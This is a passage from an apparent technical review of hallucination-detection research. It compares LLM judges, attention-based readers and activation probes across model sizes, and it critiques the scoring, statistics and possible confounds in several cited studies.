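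In English, the 20B model scores near 0.45 and the 40B model near 0.23, as if the larger model favoured "hyp2". The scores swap under Prompt 5, which reverses the answers, as expected if this explanation is correct. Neither model shows much ability to detect hallucinations in English, so the larger size could not have made detection much worse. In Swedish, the two labels are about equally common, so always giving the same answer scores 0.33, whichever label it is. The 40B model's Swedish score of 0.44 is a modest sign of real detection, while the 20B model shows no such sign at 0.31.

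### Why the larger Mixtral scored lower

A judge can lose points by choosing the wrong hypothesis or by giving an invalid reply, one with no usable choice. Mixtral 8x22B often gave invalid replies, and its share of them was the largest of any model. Gogoulou and colleagues found that the Mixtral models tended to reply that both hypotheses were hallucinations, or that neither was.

Suppose a share $v$ of a judge's replies name one hypothesis, and a share $a$ of those are right. If the judge has no preference for either label, precision is about $a$ and recall is about $va$, so

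$$F_1 \approx \frac{2va}{1+v}$$

Mixtral 8x22B's lowest score was 0.05, for translations from French with Prompt 3 in French. A judge that guessed at random on every item would have scored about 0.50. Even if only half of Mixtral 8x22B's usable replies were right, a score of 0.05 means that about 95% of its replies were unusable. The score therefore reflects the model's failure to answer and gives almost no information about how well it detects hallucinations. The smaller Mixtral scored 0.85 on the same task with the same prompt.

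The English results are less clear. The larger Mixtral scored 0.85 under Prompt 5 but 0.41 under Prompt 4. If it could tell the hypotheses apart equally well under both prompts, the lower score would mean that only about a third of its Prompt 4 replies were usable. But it could also have given more usable replies and been wrong more often. The paper charts invalid replies only as averages over the prompts, so we can't tell which happened.

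A clearer example comes from the competition, where Bui, Brech and colleagues (2024) entered several models, including Google's Gemma 7B, as described in *The Two Sides of the Coin*. With one prompt, Gemma's accuracy on the Swedish paraphrases was 0.07 and its precision was 0.47. It gave a usable answer for only about 15% of the pairs, and on those it did no better than guessing. The team also noticed that Gemma tended to put program code in its replies.

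The five-token limit may have added to the invalid replies. Judges were instructed to begin with "The answer is:" or a similar phrase. If a judge writes that phrase itself, "The answer is: hyp2" usually takes at least six tokens, so the limit cuts off the digit. One invalid reply in the paper is just the word "Hypothesis".

"Both" and "neither" are harder to classify, since each contains a judgement. A judge that replies "both" has caught the hallucination but wrongly flagged the faithful hypothesis as well. One that replies "neither" has missed the hallucination but correctly left the faithful hypothesis alone. HalluciGen gives no credit for either reply, though each would have counted as one right answer out of two if the judge had seen one hypothesis at a time.

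Much of the difference between the larger and smaller models depends on the prompt's wording. Averaged over the six tasks with English prompts, the larger Mixtral scores 0.23 lower than the smaller one across all prompts, but only 0.04 lower under Prompt 5. Llama's gain from size also shrinks, from 0.21 to 0.08. The paper's abstract describes performance as "consistent across prompts", which is accurate for Mixtral 8x7B but not for Llama 3 8B, whose scores range from 0.35 to 0.87 on the same 119 items.

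The paper doesn't single out Llama 3 8B for invalid replies, so the model seems to have often named the wrong hypothesis. But its score of 0.87 under Prompt 5 shows that it could usually tell the two hypotheses apart. Similarly, in Bui and colleagues' translation tests, the same model correctly explained under one prompt that the German word "Wirtschaftsprüferin" means a female auditor, but then mixed up the two labels. Part of the improvement from 8B to 70B may therefore come from following the question better and confusing the labels less often.

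### A fairer way to score the replies

Anyone with the models could test this easily. The experimenter would supply the words "The answer is: hyp" and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token, instead of reading its reply. This is the same idea as P(True), and it forces a choice on every pair. Running each pair in both orders and averaging the results would cancel any fixed preference for "hyp1". If the two Mixtral models then scored about the same, the reversal came from whether they answered in the required form, but if the larger one still trailed by 0.18, it was the worse detector.

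Discarding the invalid replies would be a weaker test, because a judge may fail to choose mainly on the difficult pairs, which would inflate its accuracy on the rest. Forcing a choice wouldn't help a judge that detects the error but mixes up the labels. For such a judge, the experimenter could ask about each hypothesis separately.

One baseline in the experiment, BGE-M3-zeroshot, already worked in roughly this way. It is an entailment model with about 0.6 billion parameters that computes how strongly the source entails each hypothesis. The researchers took the less supported hypothesis as its answer, so it couldn't give an invalid reply. It scored 0.90 on the English paraphrases and 0.92 on the Swedish ones. The 70B Llama beat it on the English set with three of the six prompts, but no language model beat it on the Swedish set with any prompt.

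The model's success is partly due to the task, because HalluciGen's labels are based on entailment, which the model was trained to recognise. On translations, where the source and hypothesis are in different languages, it scored between 0.73 and 0.88, and one of the stronger language models scored higher in three of the four directions. Still, its results show that detection on HalluciGen does not require a large model, so small specialised detectors are a practical option.

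### Tuning and prompt compared with size

Gogoulou and colleagues also ran the 70B Llama without instruction tuning. Averaged over the four translation directions with English prompts, it scored 0.64, almost the same as the tuned 8B model's 0.63, despite having nearly nine times as many parameters. The tuned 70B model scored 0.79. On English paraphrases, the untuned 70B model did beat the tuned 8B model, by 0.67 to 0.51.

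Tuning did not always help. The tuned GPT-SW3 20B averaged 0.35 in English, below the untuned version's 0.47. With Prompt 2, its score fell to 0.07 because it mostly gave invalid replies. With some prompts, it nearly always replied that it was hard to say without more context.

The prompt can matter as much as model size. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.51 on the English paraphrases in the study, but Dürlich and colleagues report 0.80 for the same model on the same test set, using a prompt from Bui's team. That score is close to the average of Mixtral 8x7B, which has about six times as many parameters. The comparison somewhat favours Bui's team, because they first tried several prompts on practice items, whereas 0.51 is an average over good and bad prompts. But a user who plans to rely on a judge can also try several prompts, which costs much less than running a larger model.

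### Judging real conversations

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, tested six judges on real conversations between people and chatbots. Their test set, AuthenHallu, draws on a public collection of one million conversations from April to August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two exchanges, each a user's query and the model's response, and removed toxic, duplicate and incomplete ones. They then grouped the rest by topic, dropped the groups that mostly asked for stories or code, and sampled 400 conversations from the remaining groups in proportion to each group's size.

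Annotators marked 251 of the resulting 800 responses (31.4%) as hallucinated. Of these, 157 conflict with known facts, 85 conflict with the user's request and 9 contradict themselves or the earlier conversation. The hallucinations are natural, but they come from old models. Vicuna-13B, a chatbot from 2023, appears in nearly half of the conversations.

The labels are less certain than HalluciGen's. Three people labelled the first 200 conversations independently, and one of them labelled the other 200 alone. Scoring one annotator's labels against another's gave an average F1 of 0.738. A judge with an F1 in the low 0.70s would therefore agree with the labels about as well as one annotator agreed with another.

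Each judge received one query and response, along with a definition of hallucination, and had to reply "Hallucination" or "No Hallucination". In another run, the judge also received the first exchange when assessing the second. The table values are percentages. Specificity and balanced accuracy are calculated from the published precision and recall and the number of hallucinated responses.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with context | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
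|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B** | 62.0 | 27.9 | 38.5 | 36.7 | 92.2 | 60.0 |
| **Qwen-2.5-7B** | 53.9 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 80.5 | 65.2 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 54.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 48.1 | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| **Gemma-3-27B** | 53.9 | 72.1 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| **Qwen-3-32B** | 63.3 | 64.5 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 56.9 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 48.5 | 84.2 | 65.0 |

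The two best judges are fairly large, with 27 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen-3-32B has the highest F1 without context, at 63.91%. But the largest judge, Llama-3.3-70B, does no better than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Its F1 is only three points above the 47.8% that a program would get by flagging every response. Mistral-7B is well below that baseline, although its balanced accuracy of 60% shows that it does better than chance. Its F1 is low mainly because it flags only 14% of the responses.

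In balanced accuracy, the larger Qwen leads the smaller by 8.5 points, more than three standard errors. The two Llamas tie at 65% because the larger one raises fewer false alarms but misses more hallucinations. Neither pair isolates the effect of size, because Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 are different generations, as are Llama 3.1 and 3.3. Qwen's improvement could therefore come from newer training as much as from extra parameters.

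Ren and colleagues also combined judges by majority vote, but all three combinations they tried had lower F1 scores (58.9% to 62.7%) than Qwen-3-32B alone. They infer that the judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority often confirms an error instead of correcting it.

The ranking changes with the task. When the researchers told the judges that a response was hallucinated and asked which of the three kinds it was, Gemma-3-27B did best, with a weighted F1 of 69.9%. Qwen-3-32B, the best detector, scored 40.9%, below the 48% from always answering that the response conflicts with known facts. On this task the larger model did better in both families, by 24 points for Qwen and 4 for Llama.

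Llama improved greatly with size on HalluciGen but not on AuthenHallu. The opposite seemed more likely, since most AuthenHallu errors are factual and a larger model can store more facts. However, the two studies used different Llama releases and different prompts. Ren and colleagues used only one prompt for judging single responses. On HalluciGen, a change of wording raised Llama 3 8B's score from 0.37 to 0.87, so a different prompt on AuthenHallu might well have produced a gap between the two Llamas' scores or changed the ranking of the six judges.

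## Seven reader models from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters: the plateau result

Singh and colleagues ran seven reader models over the same answers and trained a classifier on each model's activations. The reader models weren't asked for a reply, so they couldn't lose points for answering in the wrong form, as some prompted judges did. On RAGTruth, the main test set, the best and worst models differed by only 0.023 AUROC, although the largest has eighteen times as many parameters as the smallest. They conclude that detection quality "saturates across scale".

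The narrow band of RAGTruth scores is useful to anyone who wants a detector that needs little compute, but it is much weaker as evidence that size doesn't matter. On the other test sets, the larger model of each family nearly always did better. Parts of the experiment's design would also have kept the RAGTruth scores close together even if larger readers were better at detecting hallucinations.

### From attention weights to a verdict

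For each example, the reader model processes the source, the question and the answer in a single pass. The experimenters record its internal activations during the pass and compute eighteen signals from them. Some signals have a separate value for every layer or attention head, so each example yields between 491 and 2,135 numbers, depending on the reader.

Most of those numbers describe attention. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. For each token, a head computes weights, written $\alpha$, that add up to 1 and measure how much the token draws on each token before it. The second signal is the share of attention that the answer gives to the source, measured separately for each head. If a head puts 0.40 of its weight on the source, 0.35 on the question and 0.25 on earlier words of the answer, its source attention is 0.40. The idea is that an invented statement draws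 less on the source than a faithful one.

The third signal is the entropy of the attention weights,

$$-\sum_t \alpha_t \log \alpha_t$$

which is zero when a head puts all its weight on one token and highest when it spreads the weight evenly. Singh and colleagues expect faithful answers to show broad attention, and hallucinated ones to show attention that collapses onto a few tokens. But another of their signals divides source attention by entropy, on the theory that narrow attention to the source is a sign of good grounding. This conflict doesn't hurt the detector, because the classifier learns from labelled examples which direction is suspicious. It does mean that a high score confirms neither theory.

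Three more signals look at the answer token by token. For answer token $i$, the grounding score is its source attention averaged over all $N_L$ layers and $N_H$ heads per layer:

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{N_L N_H}\sum_{l,h}\sum_{t \in S}\alpha_{i,t}^{l,h}$$

where $S$ is the set of source tokens. The signals are the minimum, the variance and the slope of $\tau_i$ along the answer. Suppose five tokens have grounding scores of 0.30, 0.28, 0.31, 0.05 and 0.26. Their average of 0.24 looks unremarkable, but the minimum of 0.05 points to the fourth token, which might be an invented name.

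The other signals include the size of the activations in each layer and how improbable the answer is under the reader model. Three signals don't use the reader model: the answer's length relative to the source, the share of words the two have in common, and the score of a separate hallucination detector, HHEM-2.1.

A stacked classifier turns all of this into a probability. Four classifiers (a logistic regression and three that combine many decision trees) each make a prediction, and another logistic regression learns how much weight to give each. Singh and colleagues trained a general version on five datasets totaling 72,135 examples, with 15% held out for validation and 15% for testing. They also trained a specialist version on only 10,563 RAGTruth examples, which produced their best RAGTruth scores.

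They report that source attention and entropy account for over 88% of feature importance in one of the tree-based classifiers. But these two signals make up between 85% and 96% of the input features, so their share of importance would be roughly 88% even if every feature mattered equally.

### The two main test sets

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six models respond to each of 2,965 source texts, relying on the text supplied, for a total of 17,790 responses. The models answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarised news articles, or described a restaurant or bar from structured data. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported spans in each response, and they agreed on whether a response contained any in 91.8% of cases. In one response, a model recommends having a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures, but the passage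 gives 24 to 30 weeks. A statement that is true but missing from the source also counts as a hallucination, so the labels measure faithfulness to the source.

LLM-AggreFact comes from *MiniCheck* (2024), which combined existing datasets that pair model-written claims with the documents they should agree with. Singh and colleagues used 12,948 of its examples and kept all of them out of training. LLM-AggreFact therefore tests whether a detector still works on unfamiliar material, while RAGTruth tests it on the kind of material it learned from.

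### Scores of the seven readers

The LLM-AggreFact column gives balanced accuracy, and the rest give AUROC.

| Reader | RAGTruth | LLM-AggreFact | MedHallu | ANLI | MiniCheck-Synthetic | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 0.5B** | 0.825 | 0.678 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.784 | 0.999 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 0.835 | 0.690 | 0.990 | 0.938 | 0.838 | 1.000 |
| **Gemma-2 2B** | 0.814 | 0.678 | 0.965 | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.999 |
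| **Gemma-2 9B** | 0.837 | 0.699 | 0.985 | 0.927 | 0.835 | 1.000 |
| **LLaMA 3B** | 0.824 | 0.671 | 0.977 | 0.901 | 0.809 | 0.999 |
| **LLaMA 8B** | 0.819 | 0.686 | 0.983 | 0.917 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| **Pythia 1.4B** | 0.819 | 0.687 | 0.952 | 0.881 | 0.803 | 0.997 |

Singh and colleagues emphasise that the RAGTruth scores are close, that the 0.5B Qwen beats four larger models, and that the 3B LLaMA beats the 8B one. They conclude that model family matters more than size. But Gemma-2 has both the lowest and the highest RAGTruth scores, so the largest gap between any two models is between two sizes of the same family. At 7 to 9 billion parameters, the three families differ by 0.018, which is no larger than that gap.

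Excluding HaluEval, where every reader scores almost perfectly, there are fifteen comparisons in the table between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. The larger model scores higher in all but one, LLaMA on RAGTruth. On ANLI, a set of entailment problems, and MiniCheck-Synthetic, which contains artificial factual errors, the gains range from 0.016 to 0.054, so even the smallest is more than two-thirds of the 0.023 band.

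Scores on MedHallu, a set of medical hallucinations, are all high, which makes the gains look smaller than they are. The 0.5B Qwen misranks 2.6% of the pairs of hallucinated and correct answers, and the 7B Qwen misranks 1.0%. Gemma-2's errors fall from 3.5% to 1.5%, and LLaMA's from 2.3% to 1.7%. Singh and colleagues attribute the gains to the larger models' greater biomedical knowledge. They didn't test this, and the gains on ANLI suggest that larger readers may also be better at comparing two texts.

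On HaluEval, larger readers have almost no room to improve because the smallest already scores 0.999. That score seems to depend on training with HaluEval's own examples. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports that four detectors built for the task, including a 7B version of MiniCheck, score between 0.77 and 0.84 on HaluEval's question-answering part. A classifier trained on thousands of HaluEval's ChatGPT-written hallucinations can probably learn to recognize their wording without checking any facts.

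### How much of the band could be chance

Singh and colleagues' RAGTruth test set has about 2,260 rows. They don't report its base rate, but it can be estimated. They started with 15,090 rows, the size of RAGTruth's official training portion according to *LUMINA* (2025). Niu and colleagues found hallucinations in 43.1% of all responses, and the rate in the official test portion is 34.9%, so the rate in the official training portion must be about 44.5%. At that rate, Singh and colleagues' test set has roughly 1,010 hallucinated and 1,250 correct answers. For an AUROC of 0.82, the Hanley–McNeil formula then gives a standard error of 0.009. The true standard error is probably a little higher, because the formula assumes independent examples and some of the answers share a source.

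If the scores of two readers have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference is also 0.009. The 3B LLaMA leads the 8B by 0.003 in the paper's main results and by 0.005 in its summary by size, about half a standard error at most. Qwen's gain of 0.010 is about one standard error, and Gemma's gain of 0.023 is about two and a half.

Under the same assumptions, chance alone would separate the best and worst of seven equally good detectors by about 0.018, which is most of the 0.023 gap that Singh and colleagues observed. So the experiment is good evidence against a large effect of model size on these scores, but it can't rule out a modest one. The three readers with at least 7 billion parameters did score about 0.01 higher on average than the four smaller ones.

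A paired test would be more precise and would need no new data. The experimenter draws test rows at random with replacement, computes both readers' AUROCs on those rows, and records the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the spread of the differences shows how uncertain the gap is, without a guess at the correlation.

The LLaMA reversal is doubtful for another reason. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made its 3B model by pruning the 8B model (removing parts of the network) and then training the result to imitate the outputs of the 8B and a 70B model, so it isn't surprising that the 3B does about as well as the 8B. On LLM-AggreFact the 8B leads by 0.015. With 12,948 examples, the standard error of that gap is around 0.005, so this result is much more reliable than the one on RAGTruth.

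The two Gemma-2 models also differ in more than size. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google trained both by distillation, using a larger model's outputs. But the 9B was trained on 8 trillion tokens and the 2B on only 2 trillion, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). Some of Gemma's gain may come from the extra data.

### Information that every reader shared

HHEM-2.1 is a trained hallucination detector from the company Vectara. Vectara's announcement of the model, *HHEM 2.1*, includes an example of a film summary that names a director and a writer whom the source never mentions. HHEM-2.1 scores the summary 0.26 out of 1 for consistency, whereas the first version scored it 0.98.

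The classifier receives the same HHEM score for a given answer whichever reader is being tested. *RAGognizer* reports that the open version of HHEM-2.1 alone reaches an AUROC of 0.717 on RAGTruth's question-answering part. The classifier would therefore still have a fairly good detector even if a reader's activations were useless, which raises the weakest readers' results most and narrows the gaps between readers. Singh and colleagues report no results without HHEM, so the size of this effect is unknown. They could measure it by training one classifier on only the three signals that need no reader, and others with HHEM removed.

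The readers also all have information about the type of text they process. In RAGTruth, 68.6% of the descriptions from structured data contain a hallucination, compared with about 30% of the answers and summaries. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested a rule that flags all descriptions from structured data and only those. It had an AUROC of 0.712 on the responses of Llama-2 7B, compared with 0.733 for ReDeEP, a well-known detector that uses the generator's own attention. A probe they trained to recognise this task from activations made no errors.

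The generator also matters, because GPT-4 hallucinated far less often than the Llama-2 models. Niu and colleagues published the number of hallucinated responses for each combination of task and generator. Based on those counts, a program that scored each response by the hallucination rate of its combination would have an AUROC of 0.84 over all of RAGTruth. That is slightly higher than the best of the seven readers, although the program never compares a response with its source.

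This doesn't prove that the seven detectors work that way. A reader model's input doesn't identify the model that wrote the text, though style and length may give clues. But a 0.5B model can surely distinguish structured data from a news article as well as a 9B model can, and any part of the score that comes from this distinction will be the same at every size. Scoring each task separately would remove that part, but Singh and colleagues report only combined scores for the three tasks.

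The paper reports scores by generator, which range from 0.814 to 0.849 for its two best readers, and presents them as evidence that the detector works equally well on all six generators. However, the processed data had no generator labels, so the scores are for what the limitations section calls "synthetic groupings" of 377 rows each. They can't show how the detector performs on responses from GPT-4 or any other generator.

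### Shortened sources and labelled data

Singh and colleagues cut the sources to 1,200 characters, or about 200 words. They describe this as a training setting, but the RAGTruth test rows come from the same processed data and were presumably cut too. Two thirds of RAGTruth's news articles have more than about 370 words, so for most summaries the reader would have received roughly half of the article or less. If a summary correctly reports something from the missing text, the reader can't distinguish it from an invention. A larger reader can't recover the missing text either, so the cut limits every reader in the same way.

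The cut may also have lowered scores on LLM-AggreFact, whose sources average around 3,000 characters. All seven readers scored 5.1 to 7.9 percentage points below MiniCheck-FT5, a specialised detector with only 770 million parameters. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in source length and predict that retraining with longer sources would reduce it to between one and three points, but they haven't tested this.

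Labelled examples from the right domain helped about as much as a better reader. Switching from the general classifier to the RAGTruth specialist raised every reader's AUROC by between 0.013 and 0.023, and replacing the worst reader with the best raised it by 0.023. Niu and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that Llama-2 13B trained on RAGTruth's labels reached an F1 of 78.7%, compared with 63.4% for a prompted GPT-4 Turbo. For a team that has thousands of labelled answers of the kind it needs to check, the seven-reader experiment supports using the 0.5B model, whose AUROC is only 0.012 below the best.

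The scores on RAGTruth may benefit not only from familiar material but also from sources shared between the training and test sets. The official split keeps all six responses to a source on the same side, so the test sources are new to the detector. Singh and colleagues instead divided the official training portion again, 70/15/15. They describe this split as stratified, meaning that certain groups have equal proportions in each part, but they don't mention keeping responses to the same source together. If they assigned rows at random, nearly every test row would share its source with at least one training row, because the chance that all five other responses to that source fall outside the training set is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%.

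If an article is hard to summarise, several of the six models may hallucinate about it. A classifier that has learned to recognise the article's attention patterns could then flag a new summary of it without checking the summary. Nobody has measured whether this happened. If it did, it would inflate all seven scores, and the differences between readers would be a weaker measure of how well they compare an answer with a source they haven't seen before.

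### Is 0.837 a ceiling?

Singh and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the task and the quality of the signals limit detection scores, and that a larger reader can't raise that limit. A later experiment shows that higher scores are possible on this task. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, ran four reader models over RAGTruth, averaged the activations of one middle layer across each response, and trained a logistic regression on the averages. They used no HHEM score or attention signals, and they tested on the 2,700 responses in the official test set.

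| Reader | AUROC, all activations | AUROC, reduced to 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 3B** | 0.851 | 0.879 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 0.810 | 0.884 |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | 0.801 | 0.894 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.786 | 0.888 |

The right-hand scores are 0.04 to 0.08 higher than those of the seven readers. The test rows differ, so the exact gap means little, but a reader model can clearly score above 0.837. *TPA* (2025) reports that another method reached 0.910 on the responses of a single generator, Mistral-7B.

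The two columns rank the Qwen models in opposite orders. With all activations, the larger readers do worse because they have more activations per token (5,120 in the 14B, 2,048 in the 3B), which gives the regression more weights to overfit to the same 15,090 training responses. When Rathmayr and colleagues compressed the activations to 512 numbers before fitting the regression, overfitting almost disappeared and the scores rose with model size.

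The same thing could explain the LLaMA reversal. The 8B LLaMA supplies 2,135 numbers per example, the most of the seven readers, while the 3B supplies 1,419, and the specialist classifier was trained on only 10,563 examples. But the general classifier was trained on almost five times as many, and the 3B still leads by 0.003 with it. Both gaps are well within chance, so the reversal may not be real.

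The four readers are again close on RAGTruth as a whole, only 0.015 apart even with compressed activations. On news summaries alone, their scores vary much more, from 0.770 to 0.838, and the 14B model scores highest. The same models also differ more as judges. Rathmayr and colleagues prompted each one to say whether the response contained anything unsupported and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Within the Qwen family, AUROC rose with size from 0.661 to 0.728, a gain more than four times as large as the probe's. A small model's activations may hold most of the information needed for detection, even if the model uses it poorly in its own verdict.

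### The explanation from attention design

Singh and colleagues suggest that family matters more than size because each family organises its attention heads differently. They found that attention best separates hallucinated from faithful answers earlier in the network in Qwen2.5 than in LLaMA. But they never compared models that differ only in this respect, so they can't attribute differences in detection to attention design.

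They also cite a score that weights each attention head by how well it separates the two kinds of answer. This weighted score beats the plain average of source attention by 0.43 to 0.52 AUROC, and they take Qwen's larger gain over LLaMA's as a sign that Qwen's heads are more specialised. But larger gains don't go with better detection. Pythia has the largest gain but one of the lower RAGTruth scores, and in every family the larger model gains less than the smaller one. Much of the gain may not come from the weighting. Hallucinated answers should draw less attention to the source, so the plain average probably has an AUROC far below 0.5, and reversing its sign would raise an AUROC of 0.25 to 0.75.

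They suggest that Gemma-2 9B's lead on LLM-AggreFact comes partly from its alternating layers, some of which can attend to the whole text and others only to a local window. They believe that attention to the source concentrates in the whole-text layers. But *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* gives the local window as 4,096 tokens. A source of 3,000 characters takes up fewer than 1,000 tokens, so in a typical example the local layers can attend to the entire source too.

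## Probes on 25 models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters: a rising curve

Lee and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 25 models and found that, within a family, the larger model almost always detected hallucinations better. On TruthfulQA, AUROC rose from 0.87 for the smallest model to 0.98 for the largest. By contrast, the seven reader models' RAGTruth scores were only 0.023 apart. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because part of the difference comes from how AUROC behaves near its maximum. Another part probably comes from the texts, since the 25 models processed right and wrong answers prepared in advance.

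### From a mean difference to a probe

The probe uses the activations at the last token of an answer, when the model has processed the question and the whole answer. For each answer, one layer gives a list $h$ of activations. Averaging these lists over the hallucinated answers gives $\mu_H$, averaging over the correct ones gives $\mu_C$, and the difference

$$\delta = \mu_H - \mu_C$$

points from the typical correct answer towards the typical hallucinated one. The simplest detector scores a new answer by $h\cdot\delta$, which measures how far its activations lie in that direction. Over three models and three datasets, this had an average AUROC of 0.834.

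Lee and colleagues then removed the part of every $h$ that lies along $\delta$, and a logistic regression on what remained scored 0.499. This collapse is mathematically guaranteed, because once both classes have the same mean, the best weights for a logistic regression are all zero. Lee and colleagues take it as evidence that the mean difference dominates the signal, but it would happen with any two classes. A small neural network gives better evidence that the signal is simple. It can learn curved boundaries, yet its AUROC stayed within 0.002 of the logistic regression's. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result, with gaps of at most 0.010 in 12 combinations of model and dataset.

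Logistic regression does better than $\delta$ alone because it can use activations that carry no information about hallucination by themselves. Suppose one activation is 1 point higher on average for hallucinated answers but varies by several points with the topic, while a second activation varies only with the topic. The second has the same average in both classes, so $\delta$ gives it no weight. A regression can learn to subtract it from the first, which cancels the effect of the topic and leaves the 1-point difference.

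With thousands of weights and only a few thousand examples, the regression can also fit coincidences. A penalty on large weights limits this. The probe minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \text{loss}_i$$

where $\text{loss}_i$ measures how badly it predicts example $i$, and a smaller $C$ makes the penalty matter more. With $C = 0.001$ the average AUROC was 0.952, compared with 0.928 without a penalty.

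The best layer differed between models. On TruthfulQA, it was the 14th in Llama-3.1 8B and the 18th in Qwen2.5 7B. Lee and colleagues therefore score every layer by cross-validation on the training examples, fit a separate probe to each of the five best, and average the five probabilities. This method, LayerMix, scored 0.954 on average, barely above the best single layer's 0.952, but it doesn't require using the test scores to choose a layer. When they asked the same three models for P(True), the average was only 0.660.

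### Answers prepared in advance

The paper uses what it calls a paired-example design, in which a model processes a question with a right answer and, separately, the same question with a wrong one. For the TruthfulQA question about smashing a mirror, the right answer might predict only broken glass and the wrong one seven years of bad luck. All 25 models are reader models, which means they receive the same text and write nothing themselves.

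The test used 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA, 20,000 from the dialogue part of HaluEval and 5,848 from FaithDial. Lee and colleagues trained each probe on four fifths of a dataset, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated the fifths until they had tested every example.

### A rise in 40 of 42 steps

These are the LayerMix scores for every family with at least two sizes. All the models are instruction-tuned.

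| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2 0.5B** | 0.867 | 0.928 | 0.915 |
| **Qwen2 1.5B** | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.942 |
| **Qwen2 7B** | 0.947 | 0.965 | 0.958 |
| **Qwen2.5 1.5B** | 0.917 | 0.950 | 0.945 |
| **Qwen2.5 3B** | 0.925 | 0.955 | 0.946 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.963 |
| **Qwen2.5 32B** | 0.970 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
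| **Qwen3 0.6B** | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.918 |
| **Qwen3 1.7B** | 0.909 | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| **Qwen3 4B** | 0.940 | 0.960 | 0.948 |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 0.952 | 0.966 | 0.958 |
| **Qwen3 14B** | 0.962 | 0.972 | 0.963 |
| **Llama-2 7B** | 0.936 | 0.963 | 0.955 |
| **Llama-2 13B** | 0.941 | 0.966 | 0.960 |
| **Llama-2 70B** | 0.961 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| **Llama-3.1 8B** | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| **Llama-3.1 70B** | 0.979 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
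| **Llama-3.2 1B** | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| **Llama-3.2 3B** | 0.935 | 0.961 | 0.950 |

AUROC rises in 40 of the table's 42 steps from one model size to the next within a family. Lee and colleagues call the increase "monotonic" (never reversing) across all families, which is nearly right. Both exceptions are on HaluEval and involve the largest model of a family. Qwen2.5 falls from 0.974 at 14B to 0.968 at 32B, and Llama-3.1 falls from 0.971 at 8B to 0.970 at 70B.

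With 20,000 examples and the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.001 for these differences. Llama's change could easily be chance, but Qwen's drop is about five standard errors. It also lowers Qwen2.5's average over the three datasets from 0.968 to 0.967. With the best single layer instead of LayerMix, Llama-3.1 falls on HaluEval too, from 0.970 to 0.965. The HaluEval results therefore show no sign that detection improves beyond about 14 billion parameters.

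In the paper's summary, models below 2 billion parameters start between 0.86 and 0.91 and the largest approach 0.98. Those figures apply only to TruthfulQA. On HaluEval, scores across all the models range from 0.925 to 0.974.

Model family matters less here than in the seven-reader experiment. The instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from seven releases, differ by at most 0.019 on TruthfulQA (0.936 to 0.955), while Qwen3 gains 0.091 from its smallest size to its largest. Newer training can still make up for a large difference in size. Llama-3.1 8B is within 0.006 of Llama-2 70B on TruthfulQA and slightly ahead of it on HaluEval. Instruction tuning also raised Llama-3.1 8B from 0.941 to 0.955, more than half the gain from moving to 70B.

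### The same scores as remaining error

AUROC can't exceed 1.0, so gains must shrink as scores approach it. The remaining error, 1 − AUROC, is the share of pairs of hallucinated and correct answers that the detector misranks. The table shows both measures for TruthfulQA. Because the steps in model size are uneven, the last column gives the average fall in error per doubling of parameters.

| Model | AUROC | Gain | Remaining error | Fall per doubling |
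|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 0.6B** | 0.871 | | 0.129 | |
| **Qwen3 1.7B** | 0.909 | 0.038 | 0.091 | 21% |
| **Qwen3 4B** | 0.940 | 0.031 | 0.060 | 29% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 0.952 | 0.012 | 0.048 | 20% |
| **Qwen3 14B** | 0.962 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 25% |
| **Qwen2.5 1.5B** | 0.917 | | 0.083 | |
| **Qwen2.5 3B** | 0.925 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 10% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 0.948 | 0.023 | 0.052 | 26% |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | 0.968 | 0.020 | 0.032 | 38% |
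| **Qwen2.5 32B** | 0.970 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 5% |
| **Llama-3.1 8B** | 0.955 | | 0.045 | |
| **Llama-3.1 70B** | 0.979 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 22% |

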